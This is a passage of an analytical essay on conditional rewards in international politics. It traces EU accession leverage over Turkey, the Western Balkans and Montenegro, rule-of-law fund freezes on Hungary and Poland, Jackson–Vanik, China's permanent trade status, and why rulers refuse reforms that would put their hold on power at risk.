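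Domestic causes explain the later reversal better. The AKP won the 2007 election and, in 2010, a referendum that changed how Turkey chose its senior judges. Once it no longer feared the courts, it had less reason to make them independent. In December 2013 prosecutors opened a corruption investigation that reached the families of ministers, and independent courts now threatened the people in power. After a failed coup in July 2016 the government jailed tens of thousands of people, and in 2017 it won a referendum to strengthen the presidency. By then C was so high that even a sincere offer of membership would probably have failed.

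Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier accept something close to this. In a 2019 article for a London School of Economics blog, *Why the EU should open accession negotiations with Albania and North Macedonia*, they write that compliance costs in Turkey had "certainly" reached the point where they might be prohibitive even if the EU restored its credibility.

Turkey's crackdowns also weakened the promise, since each one made it easier for European opponents to refuse membership. But the leading opponents had stated their position while Turkey was still reforming. Most plausibly, the weak promise stalled reform after 2005 and left reformers with little to offer voters, and the rulers' growing stake in unchecked power then led them to reverse the reforms.

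### The migration deal of 2016

In 2015 more than 850,000 people crossed the sea from Turkey to Greece. The EU now needed Turkey's help, which weakened its bargaining position. The Commission held back its yearly report on Turkey, which criticized the state of press freedom, until after the Turkish election of November 1.

EU leaders and Turkey announced a deal on March 18, 2016. Turkey would take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands, and for every Syrian it took back, the EU would resettle another Syrian from Turkey. The EU would spend up to €6 billion on refugees in Turkey, open another chapter of the membership talks and speed up work on visa-free travel. Two weeks earlier, the Turkish authorities had seized *Zaman*, a leading opposition newspaper. The EU went ahead with the deal, and crossings fell sharply.

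Turkey was offered these benefits in exchange for controlling its borders, and it did not have to liberalize to receive most of them. In the formula, r had risen, because a government that ignored the political conditions could still expect money, summits and a new negotiating chapter.

The EU did hold to one political condition. To get visa-free travel, Turkey had to meet 72 requirements, including narrowing its anti-terrorism law. It met most of them, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan refused to change the law, and the EU withheld visa-free travel. So the deal weakened the EU's conditions but did not end them. It also did not make the promise of membership more believable, because opening a chapter did not commit any member state to admit Turkey.

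Turkey's EU accession talks have been stalled since 2018. In November 2026 the European Commission found that legal action against elected officials, opposition figures and civil society in Turkey had intensified, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026).

### The promise to the Western Balkans

EU leaders declared at Thessaloniki in June 2003 that the future of the Balkans lay within the Union. Croatia joined ten years later, and no country has joined since.

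In the Freedom House data that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier use, democracy scores for the region, including Turkey, rose after 2003, leveled off around 2009 and declined from 2013. The quality of administration improved more steadily. Governments could train officials and draft regulations without risking their hold on office.

The reward of membership and the threat of exclusion were as strong as they had been for Slovakia, but the promise of membership had become less credible. By the autumn of 2015, 51% of people in the EU opposed further enlargement. The Commission that took office in 2014 merged the enlargement portfolio with relations with the wider neighborhood, which candidates could read as a loss of interest. Several member states did not recognize Kosovo as a country.

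Complying was also harder for these governments. Their countries started out poorer and less democratic, and some had recently been at war. In addition to the ordinary conditions, the EU asked them to hand over war-crimes suspects and settle disputes with their neighbors. The EU also sometimes preferred stability to reform. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that competition with Russia led the EU to value a pro-Western course in the region at the expense of democracy.

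### North Macedonia changes its name

Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and passed laws quickly. From 2009 the Commission repeatedly recommended opening membership talks, but Greece, which has a region called Macedonia, vetoed them over the country's name. Lawmaking slowed, and Prime Minister Nikola Gruevski's party increased its control over the state, as wiretaps published in 2015 revealed. The EU's enlargement commissioner, Johannes Hahn, admitted in 2017 that the handling of the dispute "was clearly not helpful for stabilizing the country".

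Few governments have made such a visible concession before receiving the promised reward as Macedonia's did under a new prime minister, Zoran Zaev. In June 2018 he agreed with Greece to rename the country North Macedonia. More than 90% of voters approved in a referendum, but turnout was only 37%. In January 2019 parliament changed the constitution with one vote more than the two-thirds it needed.

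EU ministers put off a decision on talks from June 2018 to June 2019, and then to October. The presidents of the EU's main institutions wrote that North Macedonia and Albania had done "what we asked them to do". France blocked both countries in October, and Zaev called an early election. The EU agreed to talks in March 2020, but Bulgaria vetoed them that November in a quarrel over history and language. The EU formally began the talks under a 2022 compromise, but it will go no further until North Macedonia adds Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution.

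Zaev's opponents, who had fought the name change, have governed since 2024 and want guarantees that no further demand will follow. The Brussels Times reports that the country had still not passed the amendment in November 2026. Naming a small minority in the constitution looks like a smaller concession than renaming the state. It was probably harder to secure because the first concession went unrewarded, though a nationalist government might have refused this demand whatever had happened in 2019.

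### How good the evidence on credibility is

In their 2019 article, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier concluded that the weak promise of membership had become the main obstacle to EU influence over candidates. They wrote that the credibility of that promise was the only condition that fully matched the pattern of compliance. Turkey and Macedonia, whose prospects of joining had become the least believable, had regressed the most.

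This rests on a small comparison, which their earlier conference paper summarizes in four rows: the eastern European countries before they joined, the same countries' later record on EU law, their later record on democracy, and the current candidates. Credibility was high in the two rows where compliance was good and low in the other two. But compliance costs followed almost the same pattern, moderate or low where compliance was good and high where it was poor, so four rows are too few to separate the effects of credibility and costs. Bosnia and Kosovo don't help either, since both combined an uncertain reward with high costs and a weak state.

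Better evidence comes from what the same governments did when a particular reward was close, such as Serbia's talks with Kosovo and Croatia's cooperation over General Gotovina. In December 2010, with Croatia's negotiations nearly finished, police arrested Ivo Sanader, a former prime minister from the governing party, for corruption. Western Balkan governments also introduced secure passports and tighter border controls when the EU offered visa-free travel. Reform had not suddenly become politically easier in these countries, so the nearness and certainty of the reward is the likelier explanation. Passport and border changes were much easier than making courts independent, though, so their success is weak evidence about the hardest reforms.

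### Where the candidates stood at the end of 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the EU a strategic reason to enlarge. This makes the promise of membership easier to believe, but it can also weaken the threat to withhold it, because candidates know that the EU wants them. The EU still excludes countries, however. The Commission calls Georgia "a candidate country in name only" and says its accession process has in effect halted.

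On November 4, 2026, the Commission published its yearly enlargement package, with one-year "indicative roadmaps" for the four countries furthest ahead. The target dates below come from the Commission and from Xinhua's *EU sets out accession roadmaps, urges Ukraine to accelerate reforms* (2026). They are dates for finishing talks, and joining takes longer.

| Country | Position in November 2026 | Target for finishing talks |
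|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | End of 2026 |
| Albania | All groups of chapters open | 2027 |
| Moldova | Four groups open, conditions met for the rest | Early 2028 |
| Ukraine | Four groups open, conditions met for the rest | End of 2028 |

Montenegro closed its latest two chapters, on taxation and regional policy, on November 19. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, called the year-end goal realistic, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The EU can reopen any chapter until the two sides agree on all of them. The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) put the country slightly behind the Commission's schedule, and the final decisions had not been made by early December.

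Other candidates were making no progress. The Commission found no substantive progress in Serbia's accession talks and said Bosnia was "increasingly disengaging". In October, an electoral list that grew out of student protests won Serbia's election. The new government may hold a referendum on EU accession, according to The New Union Post.

Doubts remained among member states. In September, Montenegro's government and the EU's office there denied reports that five member states wanted to halt its accession, according to European Western Balkans' *EU Delegation denies reports of Montenegro accession slowdown* (2026). The Dutch ambassador also denied asking for a pause and said his government was still checking whether Montenegro had met the conditions for closing chapters. Since late October, member states have been discussing special safeguards for new members, and Montenegro's treaty would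 be the first to include them. Montenegro's president has objected to voting limits, as Euronews reports in *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says* (2026).

Elections are a larger risk. France votes for a president in the spring of 2027, and Spain, Italy and Poland also have important elections ahead. Maida Gorčević, Montenegro's minister for European affairs, called these votes a major test for enlargement, according to Euractiv's *La crédibilité de l'UE sera en jeu l'année prochaine*. Montenegro has been negotiating for more than 13 years, and ratification of its accession treaty would probably begin only after the French vote.

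### Whether dates and stages repair the promise

A roadmap can ease some of a candidate's doubts by making the conditions clearer and publicly committing the European Commission to a timetable, which officials would be embarrassed to abandon for no reason. Turkey's busiest period of reform came in the two years after EU leaders gave it a date. There is also some sign that the current dates are credible. In 2025 the Commission reported that Montenegro aimed to finish negotiations in 2026 and Albania in 2027, and a year later neither target had moved.

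But the member states, not the Commission, decide whether to admit a country. A roadmap does not oblige a future French president to ratify an accession treaty, and North Macedonia had years of favorable Commission reports before France and Bulgaria blocked its accession talks. Turkey was given a date only for opening talks, and its reforms slowed soon after they opened. Dates raise q when a candidate is unsure how officials will judge its reforms, but much less when it doubts that the member states will admit it.

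A different approach is to give candidates some benefits before they join. The Commission proposes to bring them into EU arrangements for energy, transport, digital services and defense, with discussions starting within six months. Its Growth Plan for the Western Balkans already pays governments as they complete agreed reforms, with up to €6 billion in grants and loans for 2024–27.

These smaller rewards come sooner and face fewer vetoes. Suppose a government is 90% sure of getting a benefit worth 15 if it complies, and certain of getting nothing if it doesn't. The offer is then worth 13.5 to the government, which outweighs a loss of 10 from passing a procurement law but not a loss of 40 from accepting an independent prosecutor who might put ministers in jail. The EU still needs the prospect of membership to get the second kind of reform.

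Partial benefits may also make membership less attractive. A country that already has 40 of the 100 on offer gains only 60 by joining, and would have to make the hardest reforms to get it. Safeguards on new members also lower B by making membership worth less, but they may raise q if nervous member states become more willing to ratify. A country with a 30% chance of joining would be better off giving up a tenth of the reward to double that chance.

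Admitting a new member would do the most to make the promise believable. Montenegro's entry could reassure Albania and Moldova, as the first group's talks reassured Slovakia and Latvia in 1998. It would reassure Ukraine less, because Montenegro has only about 600,000 people and is easy to absorb. If a member state rejected Montenegro after it had met every condition, all of these candidates would have less reason to believe the promise.

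### Jackson–Vanik after the Soviet Union

American trade law offers a second test, with a much smaller reward. In September 1994 President Bill Clinton found that Russia fully complied with the Jackson–Vanik amendment. People could leave, and the Soviet Union, whose emigration policy had prompted the law, no longer existed. Russia received ordinary tariffs and no longer needed a yearly waiver. But only Congress could release it from the law permanently, which took another 18 years.

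Members of Congress found other reasons to wait, including disputes over American poultry, pirated goods and Russia's conduct at home and abroad. Congress released Ukraine from Jackson–Vanik in 2006 but kept Russia under it. Russia's entry into the WTO in August 2012 put pressure on Congress to act, because American exporters stood to miss out on Russia's new trade concessions until Congress released it.

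Congress then attached a new human rights measure to the release. The Magnitsky Act, signed in December 2012, bars Russian officials implicated in serious abuses from the United States and freezes their assets there. It is named after Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of a huge fraud. There were good reasons for the law, but it subjected Russia to new political terms on the same day the old ones were lifted. Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children.

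The long delay did not lead Russia to close its borders again. The post-Soviet government gave up very little by letting people leave, so it needed no reward to continue. It was also already getting most of the benefit through normal tariffs. A broken or late promise does the most damage when compliance requires large sacrifices and the whole reward comes at the end, as it did for Turkey. In Russia's case, the delay more likely damaged the credibility of later American offers, though it is hard to identify a decision that it changed.

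*Jackson-Vanik Repeal Gains Momentum as U.S. Courts Central Asia* (Haidar, 2026) reports that Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan are still under the amendment and have only temporary normal trade relations. Members of Congress introduced bills to release Kazakhstan in 2023 and 2025. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, called the amendment "an absurd relic of the past" in some cases, and said that some policymakers had wanted to keep it to extract human rights concessions or pull the region away from Russia.

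Supporters of repeal now talk mainly about minerals, energy and strategy. At a House Ways and Means Committee hearing on September 2, 2026, lawmakers and witnesses presented Kazakhstan as a major source of critical minerals and an important partner (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan Takes Center Stage in U.S. House Critical Minerals Hearing*, 2026). Kazakhstan has also agreed to buy $4.2 billion of American locomotive equipment, and Uzbekistan's state airline has ordered 22 Boeing aircraft.

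Congress had still not released either country by November 4, when Bland (2026) reviewed the matter in *U.S. Midterms Hand Democrats a Central Asia Agenda They Helped Build*, and no news of a repeal had appeared by early December. The Democrats won the November elections and take control of Congress in January 2027, the same month the two founders of the Senate's Central Asia caucus retire.

If repeal comes, Kazakhstan will have little reason to see it as a reward for letting people emigrate, because it will have met the American condition for decades and repeal will have come when Washington wanted its minerals. A government that expects to be rewarded for minerals or aircraft orders, whatever it does about political rights, sees no difference between q and r.

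## What leverage remains once access is permanent

A government can reverse its reforms once it has received the reward for them. The formula (q − r) × B > C also covers this situation if q is the chance that a country keeps its access when it maintains the reforms, and r is the chance that it keeps its access when it reverses them. When access is permanent, both are 100%, so the supplier has no leverage left, however valuable the access is.

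Making access revocable lowers r. But a supplier that can revoke access over backsliding can usually also revoke it over a trade quarrel or after a change of president, so q falls too. Suppose a factory costs 60 to build and will earn 100 if its owner can keep exporting, but only 20 if the foreign market closes. An owner who is sure of access makes a profit of 40. An owner who sees an even chance of losing access expects to earn only 60, which just covers the cost, and so has no reason to build. The risk of revocation therefore makes access less valuable even if nobody revokes it, and a country with fewer such factories has less to lose if access ends.

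The EU gave its new members permanent access in 2004, and the United States decided to do the same for China in 2000.

### Hungary and Poland inside the Union

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and passed a new constitution the following year without needing any other party's votes. It filled a new media authority with its own nominees, and in 2018 friendly owners handed more than 400 news outlets to a pro-government foundation. Fidesz also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 senior judges. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this was age discrimination. Hungary changed the law and offered compensation, but most of the judges never got their old posts back.

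The Law and Justice party took power in Poland in 2015. The president, an ally of the party, refused to swear in three judges the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the constitutional court, and the new majority chose replacements. The government took control of public television. Later laws let parliament pick most members of the council that nominates judges, and created a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings.

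When Vladimír Mečiar did similar things in Slovakia in the 1990s, the EU kept his country out of the first group of candidates, but it could no longer do that to Hungary or Poland. According to Sedelmeier, a key reason the EU lost influence over democracy in the region in the 2010s was that its sanctions against backsliding members had limited credibility. But most of the countries that joined in 2004 did not follow Hungary and Poland. Accession removed a restraint, and losing it mattered most where a ruling party wanted to control the courts and had the votes to do it.

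### Why Article 7 failed

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the Union to suspend a member's voting rights in stages. First, four-fifths of the member governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's values. The leaders of all the other members must then agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. Once they have agreed, the other governments can suspend the country's rights by a qualified majority (in this case 72% of them, representing 65% of their population).

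The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Sanctions required the unanimous agreement of the other member states, so each government could block sanctions on the other. Orbán promised to veto any sanction on Poland, and the Polish government promised to protect Hungary. Ministers held hearings for years but never voted even on the first stage, which did not require unanimity. That stage could produce only a declaration with no consequences, and many governments saw little point in antagonizing a colleague whose vote they needed on other matters.

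### Tying EU money to the rule of law

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets ministers suspend payments to a member by the ordinary qualified majority (55% of governments, representing 65% of the population), so a single ally of that member can no longer block a penalty. The regulation is narrower than Article 7 because the Commission has to show that a breach of the rule of law harms the EU's finances, or seriously risks harming them, in a sufficiently direct way. That test easily covers rigged procurement but not the political capture of a television station.

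Hungary and Poland held up the Union's seven-year budget to stop the regulation. They relented when the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not apply the regulation until the Court of Justice had reviewed it. The court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission opened proceedings against Hungary that April, just after Orbán won another election. In December ministers froze 55% of the money committed to three Hungarian programs for poorer regions.

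The Commission also withheld money under other rules. Payments from the EU's pandemic recovery fund depended on agreed reforms, and regional funds depended on respect for fundamental rights. The Commission never used the 2020 regulation against Poland.

| Money withheld | Rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary: €6.3 billion in regional funds | 2020 regulation | About €2 billion expired; ministers released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
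| Hungary: about €10 billion in regional funds | Conditions on independent courts | Commission released it in December 2023 |
| Hungary: more than €10 billion from the recovery fund | Agreed reforms | Commission was still reviewing it in early October 2026 |
| Poland: up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds | Agreed reforms and fundamental rights | Commission cleared it in February 2024 |

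Unlike candidates, members can push back with their own veto. In December 2022 ministers froze a smaller share of the funding for the Hungarian programs than the 65% the Commission had proposed, as Orbán dropped his objections to a loan for Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. A year later the Commission released the €10 billion on the eve of a summit at which he could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on its courts, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission.

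### Money or voters

While Orbán and Law and Justice were in office, withholding money produced specific reforms. Poland abolished its disciplinary chamber in July 2022, when the Court of Justice was fining it €1 million a day and the Commission was withholding its recovery money, though the replacement chamber had many of the same faults. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority in 2022 and strengthened the judges' own council in 2023. Both governments had resisted such changes for years before making ones on the Commission's list, so the money is the most likely explanation. But neither government gave up its hold on public broadcasting or replaced the constitutional judges it had chosen, steps with a much higher compliance cost (C).

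Larger changes came only after elections. Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 and took office in May. By September the Commission had concluded that Hungary had fixed the problems identified in 2022 with procurement, the anti-corruption framework, conflicts of interest and the work of prosecutors, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). Ministers approved the release of the funds in October, as Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports. Orbán had resisted these demands for more than three years, when even more money was at stake, but the new government met them within months because it had little to lose.

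The frozen money may still have helped Magyar win. He could promise to get it released, which Xinhua describes as one of his government's priorities. But Hungarians had other reasons to want change. Inflation had passed 25% in early 2023, the economy had barely grown since, and Magyar had become famous in 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Budapest that eight in ten Hungarians had voted, the highest turnout since the end of communism (The Brussels Times, *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms and rule of law gains*, 2026). The turnout indicates how much people cared about the result, but it doesn't show how many of them had EU funds in mind.

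The effect of the freeze is no easier to isolate in Poland. Law and Justice came first in October 2023 with about 35% of the vote but could not form a majority. Abortion and prices mattered in the campaign, as well as Europe. Donald Tusk, who became prime minister that December, had also promised to get the frozen money released. The freeze seems to have been one of several grievances that hurt the two governments, and it seems to have had more influence on how quickly their successors acted and what they put into law.

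The Commission cleared Poland's money based on an action plan, before the new government had passed most of the reforms in it. President Andrzej Duda and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, both close to Law and Justice, then blocked much of the legislation. Supporters of the old government could say that Brussels had paid for an election result. A nationalist government that believes this will estimate q to be low, because it will expect the EU to find fault with whatever it does.

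Hungary changed its laws before ministers released the €4.2 billion, but laws may not be enough. Three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest and found that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions. One of them, the German Green Daniel Freund (2026), added in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that it remained to be seen whether the reforms would work in practice.

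### Monitoring Romania and Bulgaria

Romania and Bulgaria joined the EU in 2007, before it was satisfied with their courts or their efforts against corruption. The Commission therefore kept reporting on both countries under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, which it formally closed in September 2023. Romania had four benchmarks and Bulgaria six, including one on organized crime.

The monitoring had little force of its own. The accession treaty's safeguard clauses would have let other members stop recognizing the two countries' court decisions, but the Commission never used them and they lapsed after three years. A few governments then used entry to the Schengen area, where travelers cross borders without passport checks, as leverage instead. From 2011 the Netherlands and others cited the Commission's reports when they refused to admit Romania and Bulgaria. Both countries had met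 the technical requirements, so from their point of view the EU had added a condition after the bargain was made. They became full Schengen members only in January 2025.

Romania did far more than Bulgaria under this procedure. Its anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against a former prime minister, Adrian Năstase, and many other senior politicians, while Bulgaria convicted hardly any. Since both countries faced much the same pressure from Brussels, the difference must be largely domestic. Romania had built a specialized prosecution service before it joined, when the EU could still delay its accession, and the reports helped to protect that service from politicians who wanted to weaken it.

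Even there, the protection was incomplete. In 2017 a Romanian government issued a decree shielding officials from prosecution for some abuses of office, then withdrew it after the largest demonstrations since 1989. The following year the government forced out the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, despite the Commission's objections. Transparency International scores countries from 0 to 100 on how clean experts and businesspeople think their public sector is. Between 2012 and 2023, Romania's score rose only from 44 to 46 and Bulgaria's only from 41 to 45.

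### China's permanent trade status

The House voted 237 to 197 in May 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations once it joined the World Trade Organization, and the Senate agreed 83 to 15 in September. China joined in December 2001. Congress gave up its yearly review of China's trade status and created a commission that could report on human rights there but had no power over tariffs.

Permanent access hardly changed American tariffs on Chinese goods, which already entered at the ordinary rates. It removed the risk that Congress might one day restore the old, higher ones. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimate that this accounts for more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Their estimate depends on a model of how firms decide to invest, but it suggests that security was worth a great deal even to exporters who had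 never lost access.

The United States gave up less leverage than these figures might suggest. Since 1994, renewal of China's trade status had depended only on emigration, and Beijing had little reason to fear losing that status. The yearly review had not stopped Beijing from banning the Falun Gong spiritual movement and arresting its followers in 1999. Congress mainly lost a regular occasion to debate Chinese repression, which had given Beijing a reason to free a few prisoners beforehand.

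President Clinton had expected trade to encourage liberalization. China instead abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and imposed a harsh security law on Hong Kong in 2020. These events are strong evidence against his expectation, at least over two decades, but much weaker evidence that a yearly vote would have prevented any of them.

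Permanent trade status also did not stop the United States from restricting access later. It raised tariffs on many Chinese goods from 2018, and in April 2022 Congress withdrew normal trade relations from Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. A supplier willing to set aside its trade commitments, or to invoke national security, can recover some of its power to punish. But the United States used that power over a trade dispute and a war, and did not offer to restore either country's earlier access in return for political reform.

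### Political hold-up

The Chinese exporters' problem is an example of what Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, calls political hold-up. A country's firms build plants and train workers to serve one foreign market. Once they have done so, that market's government can demand political concessions, because the plants are worth much less without access to the market. Firms and governments that foresee this invest and trade less than they otherwise would, which leaves both countries poorer.

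Carnegie set this reasoning out in a formal model and tested it on trade between pairs of states. If fear of hold-up discourages trade, WTO membership should increase trade most between states that differ in power, type of regime and alliances, because that fear is greatest between them. She found that it did. Membership also raised fixed capital investment and trade in contract-intensive goods, whose producers depend on parts or services made for a particular buyer. Such investments are the hardest to redirect if a market closes.

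Countries choose when to join the WTO, so some of the increase could come from relations that were improving anyway. The results for contract-intensive goods and investment make this less likely to be the whole explanation, since better relations alone should also help trade in wheat or crude oil. But these results don't rule it out, because better relations would also reduce investors' fear of hold-up.

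In *WTO Membership as a Commitment Strategy* (2015), a chapter of her later book, Carnegie argues that membership works as a promise not to extort, because members face worse consequences for breaking a trade agreement. The promise protects a government from worthy demands as well as improper ones. If Washington cannot threaten China's exporters to win a vote at the United Nations, it cannot threaten them to get a dissident freed either. This security makes membership a more valuable reward, but it also stops the supplier from demanding reform.

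Another chapter, *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015), argues that international institutions displace coercion into other policy areas. The Magnitsky Act fits this argument well, since its visa bans and asset freezes fall outside ordinary tariff rules. These measures hurt the officials they name but threaten far less of a country's income than losing a market would.

### Safeguards for the next EU members

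The EU is trying to keep some leverage over future members after they join. On October 6, 2026, the Commission proposed adding stronger safeguards against "serious backsliding" to future accession treaties. In the worst cases, ministers could suspend a new member's voting rights in the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). According to BCSDN, a network of Balkan civil society groups, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg have suggested a binding ban on weakening the rule of law after entry and temporary limits on new members' votes in some areas that require unanimity. Such limits would stop a new member from trading its veto for money, as Orbán did.

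The proposals are not legally binding, and the details were still changing in late November. Euronews' *EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (2026) reported a planned 15-year probation, and six weeks later *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026) put it at ten years. The Commission also wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins.

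Candidates fear that older members will use the safeguards to put political pressure on them, which is another form of Carnegie's hold-up problem. The legal scholar Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that the clauses violate the equality of member states and of their citizens. He compares them to an Article 7 with a much broader scope and much lower thresholds that applies only to latecomers. The record makes this unequal treatment hard to defend, since the clauses would not have restrained Hungary and Poland, which had been members for years. But the EU has a practical reason for it. It can write new terms into a treaty that a candidate wants to sign, while changing the terms for existing members would need the consent of the governments it wants to restrain.

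A reward can be both secure and revocable if the supplier can withdraw it only for a few stated breaches and does not decide alone whether they have occurred. Firms and governments could then rely on access as long as the country kept to the terms, so q would stay high while r fell. A qualified-majority vote by EU ministers, based on the Commission's findings and subject to review by the Court of Justice, comes closer to this arrangement than a unanimous vote or a yearly debate in Congress. A new member can rely less on this protection if the stated breaches are broad.

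It also helps if the penalty falls on the government and leaves firms alone. Hungarian companies kept their access to the EU market throughout the freeze, so a factory owner had much less to fear than a Chinese exporter in the 1990s. The penalties did reach beyond the government, because the EU also restricted Erasmus+ exchanges and Horizon Europe research funding for universities run by public trusts. But a penalty that spares most of the economy puts only part of B at risk, which is one reason Orbán could endure it for so long.

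The length of the probation also matters. Earlier safeguard clauses on the internal market, the economy and judicial cooperation lasted three years, according to CeSPI, an Italian research institute. Orbán began dismantling checks on his power six years after Hungary joined, and Law and Justice began doing so eleven years after Poland joined. A ten-year probation would have covered the start of this only in Hungary, while fifteen years would have covered it in both countries. But a longer probation also gives the older members more time to misuse it.

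## Why rulers refuse, and where else they turn

Vladimír Mečiar turned down EU membership for Slovakia, and Viktor Orbán let Hungary go without billions of euros for more than three years. Their countries would have gained by complying, but each man had reason to expect that he would lose. Splitting the compliance cost into two parts makes the refusals easier to understand:

C = s × V

V is how much more the ruler values holding power than being out of office. The added risk, s, is the chance of losing power after reforming minus the chance of losing it after refusing.

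Putting this into (q − r) × B > C shows that a ruler will accept an added risk of up to (q − r) × B ÷ V. Suppose a president values office at 1,000 and the reward at 50, and q − r is 0.8. The offer is then worth 40, so the president will accept up to 4 percentage points of added risk. Freeing a few prisoners might add less than that. A free election that adds a one-in-three chance of losing power means an expected loss of 333, more than eight times the offer's value.

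Ousted autocrats often face prison, exile or worse, as Cottiero and Schneider (2026) note in *International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience*, so V is often very large for them. A defeated prime minister in a secure democracy goes into opposition and collects a pension, and therefore has much less to lose by accepting the same demand.

The reward, meanwhile, goes mostly to other people. If a trade agreement adds $2 billion a year to national income, exporters, workers and shoppers receive nearly all of it. The ruler gets some extra tax revenue and perhaps some popularity, but only if he survives the reform. Some of the gains may even reach business owners who can then afford to finance the opposition.

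If a supplier instead pays the government directly, the payment can raise V along with B, because a fuller treasury makes office more worth keeping. It also helps a ruler pay soldiers and supporters. Dutta, Leeson and Williamson studied foreign aid between 1960 and 2009 and found that it made democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. An increase of one standard deviation in aid raised the average democracy's score on Polity, a standard scale of democracy, by about one standard deviation and lowered the average dictatorship's score by nearly half a standard deviation. They studied aid in general, so their result is more a warning about money without enforced conditions than a test of conditional offers.

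A government can find one demand easy to meet and another ruinous. Between 2008 and 2015, the European Commission sent most of the newer EU members fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than it sent most of the older ones, according to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's figures. Poland was the main exception. Hungary kept to the rules of the single market fairly well while Orbán was taking over its courts and media, partly because market rules seldom threaten a ruler's hold on office and partly because the EU could punish breaches of them more easily.

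### Paying the ruler to accept

V is the gap between life in office and life out of it, so making life out of office safer lowers C. In South Africa, the negotiators who ended apartheid protected the jobs and pensions of white civil servants, gave the old ruling party seats in the cabinet, and offered amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes. These terms reassured many officials who could have obstructed the change. But the government had concluded that it could not stay in power indefinitely before the negotiators offered these terms, so s was already low.

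When s is high, a partial guarantee helps little. In the example above, an amnesty that removed 40% of V would reduce what the ruler loses by holding the election from 333 to 200, which is still five times what the offer is worth.

Rulers also have to believe the guarantee. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in August 2003, with rebels shelling the capital, and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria gave him up in 2006 at the request of Liberia's new elected government, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his part in Sierra Leone's civil war. His victims had a strong claim to see him tried, but any ruler offered a similar deal now has reason to doubt it. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that since 1998, the year British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, leaders implicated in atrocities have been much less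 likely to go into exile than other leaders.

Myanmar's generals wrote their own protections into the 2008 constitution rather than rely on anyone's promise. It gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block amendments, along with control of three security ministries and immunity for past acts. The army also kept its large business interests. On these terms the generals allowed a competitive election in 2015 and let the opposition take office, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. The army had kept its weapons, which let it enforce these terms but also let it break them and seize power again in February 2021.

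A deal with one person may not be enough, either. A president's pension does nothing for the police chiefs who carried out the president's orders, and they may decide whether reform goes ahead.

### Trade agreements with human rights terms

Most offers are much smaller than EU membership. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton used data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002 to compare trade agreements that make their benefits conditional on human rights with agreements that mention rights but attach no consequences. The first group includes the Lomé and Cotonou agreements between the EU and its members' former colonies. She measured repression on a five-level scale, using Amnesty International's reports of killings, torture and political imprisonment.

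A state at the second-worst level was 6% more likely to improve the following year if it belonged to an agreement with binding terms, and 2% less likely to get worse. Agreements without binding terms had no significant effect, and neither did ratifying the United Nations treaties on torture and on civil and political rights. States that improved usually moved by one level.

These modest gains concern abuses that a government can reduce without risking an election. Her cases fit this pattern. After the Rwandan army violently cleared a refugee camp, the European Commission withheld money until the government agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible. The United States refused Côte d'Ivoire trade benefits for reasons that included political pluralism and the rule of law, then granted them in return for small steps on workers' rights, including child labor on cocoa farms. Zimbabwe's government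 gave up the benefits rather than make the reforms.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, object that research of this kind neglects how countries come to join such agreements. As with applicants for EU membership, the governments that sign may be those that expect to comply anyway. Hafner-Burton had anticipated part of this objection. She found that repressive states joined binding agreements about as often as others did, and her results held when she allowed for the possibility that repression influenced membership. But a repression score does not measure a government's private willingness to reform, so her estimate is better read as an upper limit on what the terms achieved.

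### A natural experiment with EU aid

Carnegie and Marinov's study of the rotating EU presidency avoids much of this problem. They attribute the gains they found to the conditions attached to the larger aid commitments. Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* (2013), which discusses the working paper, reports that human rights slipped back faster than democracy once the money ran out. Governments that had changed only for the money would behave this way.

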